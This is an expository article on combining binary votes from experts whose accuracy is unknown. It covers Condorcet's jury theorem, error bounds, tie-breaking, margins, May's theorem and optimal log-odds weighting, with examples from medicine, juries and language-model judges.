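# Majority voting among experts of unknown competence and its probability of error

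## Combining yes-or-no votes when nobody's accuracy is known

In statistics and decision theory, the problem of majority voting among experts of unknown competence is how to turn several experts' answers to the same yes-or-no question into one decision when nobody knows how often each expert is right. Suppose a hospital asks five anaesthetists whether a frail patient's operation should go ahead, and three answer "go" and two answer "no-go". The hospital has no record of how often each anaesthetist has been right in such cases. Such a record would be hard to build because if an operation does not take place, nobody learns how it would have gone.

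Such disagreement is common. In *Go/no-go decision in anaesthesia* (Greig and colleagues, 2017), anaesthetists decided whether to proceed in 11 risky scenarios. They never reached consensus, even where national guidelines pointed to cancelling the operation, according to *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* (Yang, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025). A Dutch panel of surgeons agreed somewhat more often when judging whether patients' liver metastases were operable. *Intersurgeon Variability in Local Treatment Planning* reports consensus in 578 of their 1,149 evaluations and major disagreement in 115.

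*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in investment firms that weigh analysts' reports and in panels that review grant applications. In *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the experts are mostly language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. An expert is any source that gives a binary answer, whether a person, a medical test, a classifier or a model. The experts whose votes go into one decision form a committee.

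### The model

Much of the theory rests on a small probability model, which Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, set out in a convenient form. Every question has a true answer, the state Y, equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no. The two values have equal prior chances, and the state of one question has no bearing on the state of another. There are N experts, and expert i casts a vote X_i, also +1 or −1, which matches the state with probability

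p_i = P(X_i = Y).

Expert i's competence, p_i, is the probability that the expert votes correctly, and q_i = 1 − p_i is the probability of a wrong vote. Competence is the same for every question, whether the true answer is yes or no. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so an expert may be wrong more often than right.

The remaining assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one expert's vote does not change the probability of another's. The votes can still be correlated when the true answer is unknown. Suppose two experts have competences 0.8 and 0.7. If the true answer is yes, the second votes yes with probability 0.7 whatever the first has done. The two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. For somebody who does not know the true answer, a yes from the first therefore raises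 the probability of a yes from the second from 0.50 to 0.62. In general, the correlation between two votes is (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a special case of a formula that Parisi and colleagues prove. The votes are correlated because both depend on the true answer, and without that dependence nothing could be inferred from them.

Sevüktekin and Singer state the independence condition for pairs of experts. The usual formulas for a committee's error multiply the probabilities of all N votes, so they require the stronger condition that all the votes are jointly independent given the state. Lee and colleagues regard joint independence as untestable in practice and unlikely to hold for language models. It is more plausible for advisers who have not talked to each other, or for algorithms built on different principles, though even experts who never meet can rely on the same misleading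 evidence and err together.

### What a rule is allowed to know

A decision rule f assigns an answer, +1 or −1, to every possible pattern of votes. Its probability of error is P(f(X) ≠ Y), the chance that the committee's decision is wrong. Three experts can produce eight patterns of votes, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the best one depends on the competences. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority fails with probability 0.208, while the first expert alone fails with probability 0.1. If all three are 0.7, the majority fails with probability 0.216 and any single expert with probability 0.3. As Berend and Kontorovich (2018) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, no rule is best for every set of competences, so the choice of rule depends heavily on what the decision-maker knows besides the votes.

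Sevüktekin and Singer call a rule supervised if it takes any such side information as an input. They consider three kinds: the competences themselves, which allow the decision-maker to use the optimal weighted rule; true answers to past questions, which show how often each expert was right; and a prior distribution over the competences. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, use such a prior for a project in which volunteers looked for supernovae in telescope images. Many volunteers had classified too few images for a reliable estimate of their skill, so the prior acted like a number of earlier, imaginary observations of each volunteer. An unsupervised rule uses only the votes.

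Combining votes without knowing anyone's accuracy still requires some assumption about the experts. Consider a committee with competences p_1, …, p_N and a mirror-image committee with competences q_1, …, q_N, where q_i = 1 − p_i. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the true answer, the two committees produce the same patterns of votes with the same frequencies, because reversing every true answer turns one into the other. Nobody who sees only the votes can tell the committees apart, however many questions the experts answer. But a rule that errs with probability 0.1 on the first committee errs with probability 0.9 on the second, so an assumption is needed to exclude the mirror image. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) work in what they call a "totally unsupervised scenario", with no prior knowledge of the individual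 experts, but still assume that more than half of them are better than random. Sevüktekin and Singer appeal to the idea that experts are trying to succeed at the task.

Other authors define supervised and unsupervised rules differently, so their results are easy to misread. Berend and Kontorovich call competences "unknown" when the decision-maker estimates them from past correct answers or describes them by a prior, but Sevüktekin and Singer count both cases as supervised. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses "unsupervised" for a method that never sees a true answer but does put a prior on the human expert's error rates. Sevüktekin and Singer are not entirely consistent themselves, since they cite the same five works as Bayesian methods that need a prior and, a page later, as unsupervised methods that process many questions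 together. The strict definition, which excludes priors, is still the useful one here because the hospital in the opening example has no prior over competences.

### One question at a time, or many

Rules also differ in how many votes they look at before they decide. The table shows invented votes of four experts on six questions.

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Sum of votes |
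|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Suppose the decision-maker has to settle question 3. A single-question rule (Sevüktekin and Singer say "instantaneous") is a fixed rule that uses only the third row, where the experts split two against two. An adaptive rule takes the questions in order and uses the first three rows. Expert D opposed the other three on both earlier questions, which is a reason to discount D's vote and answer yes. A block rule uses the whole table. D opposed the other three on four of the five remaining questions, so the block rule has a firmer basis for the same answer. Both rules assume that an expert who often opposes the others is less competent. If D is in fact the only competent member of the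 committee, both rules discount the wrong expert's vote.

A block rule also delays decisions, so it doesn't help a hospital that must decide about the first patient before the sixth arrives. Adaptive rules avoid the delay but start with no information about the experts' accuracy. The one that Sevüktekin and Singer propose follows the majority until there are enough votes to reach a chosen level of confidence.

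This distinction is separate from the one between supervised and unsupervised rules. A weighted vote with known competences is supervised, yet it decides each question from a single row. Lee and colleagues use different terms. They call their method "query-conditional" when it uses the scores for one query alone. But a model generates many candidate answers to each query, and the experts judge every candidate. In the terms used here, each candidate is a separate question, so the method is already a block rule. Their "batching" pools the candidates from several queries into a larger block.

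### Majority voting and ties

Majority voting gives every vote the same weight and chooses the answer with more votes:

V(X) = sign(X_1 + X_2 + … + X_N).

In the table, majority voting gives yes for questions 1, 4 and 6 and no for questions 2 and 5. It is an unsupervised, single-question rule, and Sevüktekin and Singer remark that other meaningful rules with both properties are hard to find. Parisi and colleagues describe it as the oldest solution that needs no additional information.

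On question 3 the sum is zero, so the formula gives no answer. This can happen only when N is even. Sevüktekin and Singer let the decision-maker break ties arbitrarily, which is reasonable when yes and no have equal prior chances and nothing distinguishes the experts. Other conventions are in use, and the choice can change the probability of error substantially. With four experts, each of competence 0.7, the probability of a wrong majority is 0.084 and the probability of a tie is 0.265.

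- If a tie means that the committee makes no decision, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the chance of a wrong decision is 0.084.
- If every tie counts as an error, the convention of Berend and Kontorovich, the figure is 0.348.
- The formula in *A Large Deviations Result for Aggregation of Independent Noisy Observations* (2011) adds half the probability of a tie, which amounts to tossing a fair coin, and gives 0.216.

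The last figure is exactly the error of three such experts. A fourth vote can at most turn a two-to-one majority into a tie. It does this to a correct majority with probability 3p²q × q and to a wrong one with probability 3pq² × p. These probabilities are equal, so the gains and losses cancel and the fourth expert does not reduce the error. This is why theorems about majority voting are usually stated for odd numbers of experts.

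### Uneven priors and uneven accuracy

Equal prior chances are a convenient assumption that many real questions don't satisfy. For example, most people who take a screening test do not have the disease. If the experts are equally competent and as accurate on yes as on no, the prior does not affect the probability of error of majority voting, because the majority is wrong equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. However, the prior does affect whether majority voting is still sensible.

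Suppose the true answer is yes in 10% of cases and three experts each have competence 0.8. The majority errs with probability 0.104. Always answering no would err with probability 0.100. Answering yes only when all three experts do errs with probability 0.056.

The general correction is to add log(θ/(1 − θ)) to the weighted votes, where θ is the prior probability of yes. Kontorovich and Avital (2024) derive this as the best rule in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, and *Unsupervised Ensemble Classification with Sequential and Networked Data* (2019) includes the same term for questions with any number of possible answers. In the example, the term equals log(1/9), or about −2.2, while each vote is worth log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The prior weighs as much as 1.6 votes for no, so two votes for yes against one for no are not enough to overcome it.

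The number of votes a prior is worth depends on the experts' competence. If the experts had competence 0.6, the same prior would weigh as much as 5.4 votes. A decision-maker who knows how common the disease is, but not how competent the experts are, therefore cannot say how large a lead to require. The easy adjustment, which Sevüktekin and Singer recommend, is to break ties in favour of the answer that was more probable beforehand. Block rules can do more with the same knowledge. Jaffe and colleagues show how to estimate each expert's accuracy from the votes on many questions when the prior is known.

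Experts may also be more accurate on one kind of case than on the other. A cautious surgeon might recognise nearly every patient who should not have an operation but turn away many who should. Sensitivity and specificity then replace the single competence p_i. Sensitivity, ψ_i, is the probability of a yes vote when the true answer is yes, and specificity, η_i, is the probability of a no vote when the true answer is no. Their average is the balanced accuracy, which equals the probability of a correct vote when the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Simpson and colleagues estimate a separate accuracy for each true answer because they see no general reason to expect experts who are accurate on one to be accurate on the other.

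When an expert's sensitivity ψ_i and specificity η_i differ, their yes and no votes should carry different weights. In the rule of Kontorovich and Avital, a yes vote adds log(ψ_i/(1 − η_i)) and a no vote adds log((1 − ψ_i)/η_i), which is negative for any expert better than random. Consider three experts with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.6, who say yes too readily. A yes from one of them adds 0.87 and a no subtracts 2.48, so a single no outweighs two yeses. Majority voting counts every vote equally, and it is wrong in under 1% of the cases where the answer is yes and 35% of those where it is no, an average of 18% when both are equally common. Requiring a unanimous yes would lower the average to about 10%.

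A decision-maker who knows only the votes on the question at hand cannot make that correction, because a two-to-one split does not show which way the experts lean. Adding experts does not always help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Condorcet's theorem for this setting requires each juror to be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when he or she is innocent. If all the jurors have the same specificity and it is below one half, a larger jury convicts the innocent more often than a smaller one.

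## Experts of equal competence, from Condorcet's formula of 1785

The simplest committee to analyse has N experts with the same competence p, whichever answer is true, who vote independently given that answer. The Marquis de Condorcet calculated the probability that the majority of such a committee is right, a result now known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If p is above 1/2, the probability of error falls as experts join two at a time, and it tends to zero as the committee grows, a property called consistency. If p is below 1/2, the probability of error rises towards one.

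### What Condorcet asked

Condorcet gives the calculation near the start of his *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785). Most people who must obey a verdict or a law did not vote on it, and he wanted to know how likely it had to be correct before they could reasonably accept it. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet thought it rational to submit to a collective judgement only if that judgement was more likely to be right than one's own. In the simple model, this means comparing the reliability of the majority with the competence p of a single voter.

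The book found few readers. It has a 191-page introduction for people without mathematics, followed by 304 pages of analysis. Most of the mathematics is manageable, but the wording around it is very obscure. Pierre-Simon Laplace left Condorcet out of his short history of probability. He thought passions and conflicting interests made such questions almost always insoluble. John Stuart Mill complained that misapplications of probability had made it a disgrace to mathematics.

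According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem was then largely forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958. Black considered it of little use because he did not believe that elections have a correct outcome independent of the vote. His objection does not apply when the question is whether a patient has a disease. Brian Barry defended the theorem's importance for democratic theory in 1965, and Bernard Grofman seems to have given it its present name in 1975. Urken still counts the *Essai* among the most cited and least read works in voting theory.

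### The error as a binomial sum

Take an odd number of experts, so that there are no ties. The majority is wrong when at least (N + 1)/2 experts are wrong. The probability that k particular experts are wrong and the other N − k are right is q^k p^(N−k), where q = 1 − p. There are C(N, k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose the k experts, so the probability of error is

E(N) = Σ C(N, k) q^k p^(N−k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

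For three experts, the majority errs with probability 3q²p + q³. The first term is the probability of exactly two wrong votes, and the second is the probability of three. With p = 0.6, these are 0.288 and 0.064, so the majority errs with probability 0.352, compared with 0.4 for a single expert. The table gives the error for other values.

| Competence p | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 11 | N = 101 |
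|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.367 | 0.156 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.021 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 | 0.000013 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.00030 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The error falls along every row, but much more slowly in the top rows than in the bottom ones. A committee of 101 experts with competence 0.55 is only slightly better than five experts with competence 0.7, and 101 experts with competence 0.6 do worse than five with competence 0.9. Urken notes that Condorcet repeatedly called the competence of the voters more important than any other feature of a voting system.

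The last column should not be taken literally. No real committee has an error probability of 10⁻²⁴, because experts who rely on the same evidence can all be wrong together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infallibility in the limit is so implausible that a theorem implying it may count as an argument against its own premises.

### What two more experts add

The reason the error falls is easier to see by adding two experts to a committee of 2m − 1 members than by examining the sum. Let P(N) = 1 − E(N) be the probability that the majority is right. The two newcomers can reverse the committee's decision only if the existing members are split m to m − 1 and both newcomers side with the minority. This can happen in two ways.

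- The majority was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The probability is C(2m−1, m) p^m q^(m−1) × q².
- The majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right. The probability is C(2m−1, m) p^(m−1) q^m × p².

In the first case the newcomers spoil a correct decision, and in the second they rescue a wrong one. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives the recursion

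P(2m + 1) = P(2m − 1) + (2p − 1) C(2m−1, m) (pq)^m.

For example, when a committee of three with p = 0.6 grows to five, the two new members change a wrong decision to a correct one with probability 0.104 and a correct decision to a wrong one with probability 0.069. The probability of error therefore falls by 0.035, from 0.352 to 0.317.

Every factor in the added term is positive except possibly 2p − 1, so the sign of 2p − 1 determines whether adding two experts lowers or raises the error. Each additional pair lowers the error if p is above 1/2 and raises it if p is below 1/2, in which case the best committee is a single expert. At p = 1/2, a committee of any size errs with probability 1/2. Exchanging p and q exchanges right and wrong majorities, so the error for p below 1/2 is 1 minus the table's error for competence 1 − p. For example, 11 experts with competence 0.4 err with probability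 1 − 0.247 = 0.753, and 101 of them err with probability 0.979.

The recursion also shows that each added pair of experts lowers the error by less than the pair before it. The ratio of one gain to the previous one is pq(4m + 2)/(m + 1), which is less than 4pq and therefore less than 1. With p = 0.6, going from one expert to three lowers the error by 0.048, and going from nine to eleven lowers it by 0.020. If experts cost money, at some point another pair is not worth hiring.

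That the error falls at every step does not prove that it falls to zero. Condorcet proved this by adding up all the gains, starting from a single expert:

P(N) = p + (p − q)[pq + 3(pq)² + 10(pq)³ + …].

As N grows, the sum of the series in brackets approaches ½(1/√(1 − 4pq) − 1). Since p + q = 1, 1 − 4pq equals (p − q)². For p above 1/2, its square root is p − q, so the second term approaches ½(1 − (p − q)) = q and the limit of P(N) is p + q = 1. For p below 1/2, the square root is q − p, so the second term approaches −p and the limit is 0. Modern textbooks usually give a shorter proof using the law of large numbers. The proportion of correct votes approaches p as the number of experts grows, so if p is above 1/2, a large enough group almost always has a correct majority.

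### Even committees

When a fair coin decides ties, a fourth expert does not improve a committee of three, as the previous section showed. The same cancellation occurs when one newcomer joins any committee of 2m − 1 experts. The probability of spoiling a correct decision and the probability of rescuing a wrong one both equal ½ C(2m−1, m)(pq)^m, so

P(2m) = P(2m − 1).

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies this result to people who put one question to several AI systems. With p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 whether there are 13 advisers or 14. Adding two experts to an odd committee improves its accuracy only once the second joins. If ties count as errors, an even committee does worse than the odd committee with one fewer member, because the extra expert can create a tie but cannot break one.

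Adding a sixth anaesthetist to a hospital's panel of five would therefore not make its majority vote more reliable, if all six are equally competent and the hospital breaks ties by tossing a coin. The sixth vote could still help if the hospital had a better way to break ties, such as ordering another test.

### Bounds on the error

The binomial sum is exact but awkward for studying how the error depends on N and p. Two simple upper bounds are more convenient, and both follow from one short argument.

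Let S be the number of correct votes. The majority is wrong, or the vote is tied, when S ≤ N/2. Choose any positive number s. The quantity e^(s(N/2 − S)) is at least 1 whenever S ≤ N/2 and is positive otherwise, so its expected value cannot be smaller than the probability that S ≤ N/2. Each correct vote multiplies this quantity by e^(−s/2) and each wrong vote multiplies it by e^(s/2). Because the votes are independent, the expected value is

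(p e^(−s/2) + q e^(s/2))^N.

This is an upper bound on the error for every positive s, and the best choice is the one that makes it smallest, e^s = p/q. The expression in brackets then equals 2√(pq), which gives Chernoff's bound:

E(N) ≤ (4pq)^(N/2).

To get Hoeffding's bound, write 4pq as 1 − 4(p − 1/2)² and use the fact that 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x):

E(N) ≤ exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

Hoeffding's bound also holds when competences differ, with the average competence p̄ in place of p, provided p̄ is above 1/2. The product of the N different factors is at most the N-th power of their average, and the rest of the argument is the same. Both bounds also hold for committees with an even number of members, including when every tie counts as an error.

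| p | N | Exact error | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 0.247 | 0.799 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 | 101 | 0.021 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.078 | 0.383 | 0.415 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.000013 | 0.00015 | 0.00031 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.00030 | 0.0036 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻²³ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Neither bound is useful for a small committee of mediocre experts. At p = 0.6 and N = 11, both are above 0.79, although a single expert errs with probability only 0.4. The two bounds are nearly equal when p is close to 1/2, but Hoeffding's is much looser when p is high. At p = 0.9 and N = 101, Hoeffding's bound overestimates the probability of error by a factor of several billion, and Chernoff's by a factor of about 34.

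Chernoff's bound stays closer because it has the right exponential rate. Sasahara and colleagues note that the exact error also shrinks like (4pq)^(N/2), apart from a factor that falls only as 1/√N. For a large committee, therefore, no bound of the form c^N with c smaller than √(4pq) can be correct.

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, prove a somewhat sharper version of Hoeffding's bound for groups of neural networks that vote to classify an image or a text. They use the fact that, when N is odd, a wrong majority needs half a vote more than N/2. In the notation used here, their bound is exp(−2(N(p − 1/2) + 1/2)²/N). At p = 0.6 and N = 11 it gives 0.63 instead of 0.80, still far above the exact value. They describe the assumption of independent errors as idealised and unrealistic for such networks.

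### How many experts a given error requires

Hoeffding's bound can be turned round to find a sufficient number of experts. To be sure that the error is at most ε, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(1/ε) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For an error of 5%, the bound gives 150 experts at p = 0.6 and 600 at p = 0.55. The exact sum shows that 67 and 269 are enough. The bound is therefore more than twice the number needed, but it correctly implies that halving the distance between p and 1/2 quadruples that number. By the exact sum, the committee needs 17 experts at p = 0.7 and about 6,760 at p = 0.51.

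When p is near 1/2, the number of experts needed for a given error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of 2p − 1. On average, the correct answer leads by N(2p − 1) votes. The standard deviation of this lead is 2√(Npq), or roughly √N when p is near 1/2. The ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation is therefore about (2p − 1)√N. For the error to be 5%, this ratio has to be about 1.64, whatever p is. If 2p − 1 is half as large, √N must be twice as large, so N must be four times as large.

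The same square root appears when a committee is still too small to be reliable. For p only slightly above 1/2, the majority is right with probability about 1/2 + (p − 1/2)√(2N/π), as long as the result is not far from 1/2. A committee of 11 multiplies each expert's small advantage over chance by about 2.7. Doubling that factor would take about 44 experts.

A decision-maker who does not know p, but believes that the experts are "somewhat better than chance", cannot tell whether 17 of them are enough or whether even 6,760 are too few.

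### After the votes are in

E(N) is the probability of error before anyone has seen the votes, so it is the right figure for deciding how many experts to consult. Once the experts have voted, the decision-maker also knows the margin d, the number of votes by which the majority leads, and that changes the probability of error. Condorcet calculated both probabilities but often did not make clear which one he meant.

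Suppose h experts have voted yes and k have voted no, with h greater than k, and that the two answers had equal prior chances. If the true answer is yes, this particular pattern of votes has probability p^h q^k. If it is no, the probability is q^h p^k. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the majority is right is

p^h q^k / (p^h q^k + q^h p^k) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where d = h − k.

The common factor (pq)^k cancels, so each no vote offsets one yes vote and only the surplus counts. The number of experts does not appear in the result.

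Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers with p = 0.7. Before the vote, the majority has a probability of 0.938 of being right. If the advisers then split 8 to 6, this probability falls to 1/(1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845, the same as if only two advisers had been asked and had agreed. A user is therefore right to become less confident after seeing such a close vote.

When the margin is a single vote, the formula gives p itself, so the five anaesthetists who split three to two in the opening example are no more reliable on that patient than one anaesthetist. If p is 0.7, the committee errs with probability 0.163 over all its decisions but 0.3 on the three-to-two ones. The overall figure is lower because unanimous and four-to-one decisions are wrong less often. Condorcet saw this danger for courts, and one of his conditions for a good voting rule was that a decision should be trustworthy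 even when it passes by the smallest margin the rule allows.

List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, illustrates a consequence of the formula that can seem odd. A 12-person jury votes unanimously to convict, and a 1,000-person jury votes to convict by 507 to 493. The margins are 12 and 14, so if the jurors in both have the same competence and the prior is the same, the second verdict is more likely to be correct. With p = 0.6 and a prior probability of guilt of 0.5, the verdicts have probabilities 0.992 and 0.997 of being correct.

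The mathematics is right, but it holds p fixed, and few people would still believe that p = 0.6 after a vote of 507 to 493. A thousand such jurors should cast about 600 correct votes, and a result this close is some six standard deviations from that. If competence is unknown, the split is also evidence about competence. Suppose that the jurors in each jury share one competence and that every value between 1/2 and 1 was equally plausible before the vote. The unanimous verdict of the 12 is then right with probability 0.9999, and the verdict of the 1,000 with probability 0.67. So when competence is unknown, people are right to find a unanimous vote more convincing than a narrow one.

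### Margins and special majorities

List's main target is the practice of requiring a fixed proportion of votes, such as two thirds, for a serious decision. He first extends Condorcet's formula to unequal priors. If r is the prior probability of guilt, a margin of d for conviction makes the defendant guilty with probability

r p^d / (r p^d + (1 − r) q^d).

A court that wants to be 99% sure can solve this for d. With p = 0.6 and r = 1/2, it needs a margin of 12 votes. If only one defendant in a thousand is guilty (r = 1/1000), it needs a margin of 29. A jury of 29 would then have to be unanimous, while in a jury of 600, 315 votes (52.5%) would be enough to convict. The required margin stays the same as the jury grows, so the share of votes needed to convict approaches one half.

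Requiring a fixed proportion of votes can even make larger juries worse at convicting the guilty. If p = 0.6 and conviction requires two thirds of the votes, a jury of 12 convicts a guilty defendant with probability 0.44, but a jury of 300 does so with probability of only about 0.01, because the share of correct votes stays near 60% and rarely reaches two thirds. Condorcet had already proved this for the two-thirds rule. With a fixed margin, by contrast, the probability of a correct decision tends to one as the jury grows, for guilty and innocent defendants alike and for any p above 1/2. List concedes that a proportion may be defensible on other grounds, such as protecting minorities.

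His rule also requires the experts to be equally accurate on both kinds of case. If experts again have sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.6, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a vote of three to none makes yes correct with probability 0.93. A vote of five to two has the same margin but gives a probability of only 0.34, because these experts say yes too readily and a no from them is much stronger evidence than a yes. List proves that, at a fixed margin, the probability of yes falls towards zero as the committee grows if sensitivity is higher than specificity, and rises towards one if specificity is higher.

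### How often experts disagree

Larger committees disagree more visibly, even when all their members are competent. Sasahara and colleagues call a committee visibly divided when there are at least two votes on each side. Twenty advisers with p = 0.9 have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet they are visibly divided in about 61% of cases. In a very large committee the minority's share of the votes approaches q, so about a tenth of the members can be expected to dissent even when p = 0.9.

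As a committee grows, the probability that it is visibly divided, with at least two dissenters, and the probability that its majority is right both approach one, but generally at different rates. The chance of at most one dissenter shrinks roughly like p^N, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks like (4pq)^(N/2). The rates are equal when p² = 4pq, that is, at p = 4/5. Below this value, a large enough committee is visibly divided more often than its majority is right. This first happens with 6 experts at p = 0.6 and with 14 at p = 0.7. The value 4/5 has no special importance for the decision itself, because a committee can be divided and right at the same time. Dissent alone is therefore poor evidence that something has gone wrong, and the size of the margin is better evidence.

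Whether the experts are better than chance cannot be inferred even from the margin, because experts with competence p produce each split as often as experts with competence 1 − p. If fourteen experts split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 0.845 when their competence is 0.7, but only 0.155 when it is 0.3.

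## Why majority voting became the default, 1952 to 2025

Condorcet's formula supports majority voting only when the experts are equally competent and better than chance. In 1952 Kenneth May justified majority voting without referring to competence. Thirty years later Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for a decision-maker who knows each expert's competence, and it usually differs from majority voting. Majority voting remained the default because the better rules need information about the individual experts, and a decision-maker without that information has no reason to give one vote more weight than another.

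### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two alternatives, x and y. Each member votes for x or y or is indifferent, and a rule turns the votes into a choice or a tie. May placed four conditions on the rule.

- Decisiveness: every possible pattern of votes has exactly one result.
- Equality, now usually called anonymity: if members exchange votes with each other, the result stays the same.
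- Neutrality: if every member reverses his or her vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is x or a tie, and one member moves towards x while the others stay put, the result becomes x.

Majority voting meets all four conditions, and no other rule does. Hansen (2009) gives the short proof in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a presentation of May's result. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal and the rule chooses x, neutrality requires it to choose y when everybody reverses their vote. But the numbers haven't changed, so the rule must still choose x, which contradicts decisiveness. Equal numbers therefore give a tie. If x is one vote ahead, the vote would have been tied had one of its supporters been indifferent, so by positive responsiveness that supporter's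 vote makes the rule choose x. Further votes for x cannot undo this, and the same reasoning applies to y.

Hansen also shows that each condition is needed, by giving a rule that breaks only that condition. Counting one member's vote twice breaks anonymity, and requiring x to get twice as many votes as y breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because in a large group one member's change of mind usually has no effect. Adopting both alternatives when the votes are tied breaks decisiveness.

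The experts in the basic model cannot abstain, and an odd number of them cannot tie, so a simpler version of the argument is enough. Of the 256 possible rules for three experts, only 16 are neutral, because the decision for each pattern of votes fixes the decision for the reverse pattern. Four of these are also anonymous, and they differ only in whether they follow a unanimous vote and whether they follow a two-to-one majority. Majority voting is the only one of the four under which changing one vote from no to yes never changes the decision from yes to no.

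None of the conditions refers to a true answer, so they also hold for 11 experts of competence 0.4, whose majority is wrong three times out of four. List, in *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, accordingly describes May's theorem as procedural and Condorcet's as a result about reliability. This difference matters for the hospital in the opening example. Voters in an election are entitled to equal treatment, but a hospital does not have to give its anaesthetists' votes equal weight. If one anaesthetist is known to be better, the patient would want that vote to count for more. The hospital therefore needs another reason for anonymity, which is that it cannot tell which anaesthetist is better.

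Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, support majority voting with an argument that has the same limitation. They require that at least one member of the group agree with the outcome more than half the time, whatever the probabilities of the different patterns of votes. If no member did, reversing every decision would suit everyone at least as well. Majority voting with an odd number of members passes this test because more than half of them agree with the outcome of every vote. A rule for five members that treats them alike but sometimes sides with two against three fails it. If every vote splits this way and any two members are equally likely to be the winning pair, each member agrees with the outcome only 40% of the time. But the test measures only how often members agree with the outcome, so majority voting passes it even when all five experts are wrong.

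### The best rule for known competences

Researchers returned to the question of accuracy around 1980. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) describe the central question of *13 theorems in search of truth* as how likely a group is to be right, given its members' competence, its decision rule and its size. Nitzan and Paroush had settled which rule to use when competences are known in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments, who all want the same thing but may differ in their ability to recognise the decision that achieves it.

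Suppose the decision-maker knows all the competences, yes and no have equal prior chances, and the votes are independent given the state. For one pattern of votes x, let A be the set of experts who voted yes and B the set who voted no. The pattern has probability

P(x | Y = +1) = ∏_A p_i × ∏_B q_i if the true answer is yes, and

P(x | Y = −1) = ∏_A q_i × ∏_B p_i if it is no.

If the rule answers yes to this pattern, it adds half of the second probability to the total probability of error. If it answers no, it adds half of the first. The answer to one pattern does not restrict the answer to any other, so the rule with the smallest total error simply chooses the more probable state for each pattern. The ratio of the two probabilities is

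P(x | Y = +1) / P(x | Y = −1) = ∏_A (p_i/q_i) × ∏_B (q_i/p_i).

Its logarithm is a sum to which each yes vote adds log(p_i/q_i) and from which each no vote subtracts the same amount. The best answer is yes when the sum is positive and no when it is negative, which gives the optimal weighted rule

f(X) = sign(w_1 X_1 + … + w_N X_N), with w_i = log(p_i/q_i).

Berend and Kontorovich remark that this follows easily from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem on the best way to test one hypothesis against another. In machine learning, the same rule is called naive Bayes. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) derived it under the same assumptions and thought it important for both democratic theory and combining expert advice.

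The log-odds weight is 0 for an expert who guesses, 0.41 at competence 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7, 1.39 at 0.8, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. A single expert of competence 0.9 therefore outweighs five of competence 0.6, but not six. Below competence 1/2 the weight is negative, so the rule counts the expert's yes as a no. That may be right for a medical test that is usually wrong, but voters in an election would hardly accept it. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, avoids the problem by giving every voter a weight of at least 1, but the resulting rule is no longer the best possible.

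### When equal weights are the best weights

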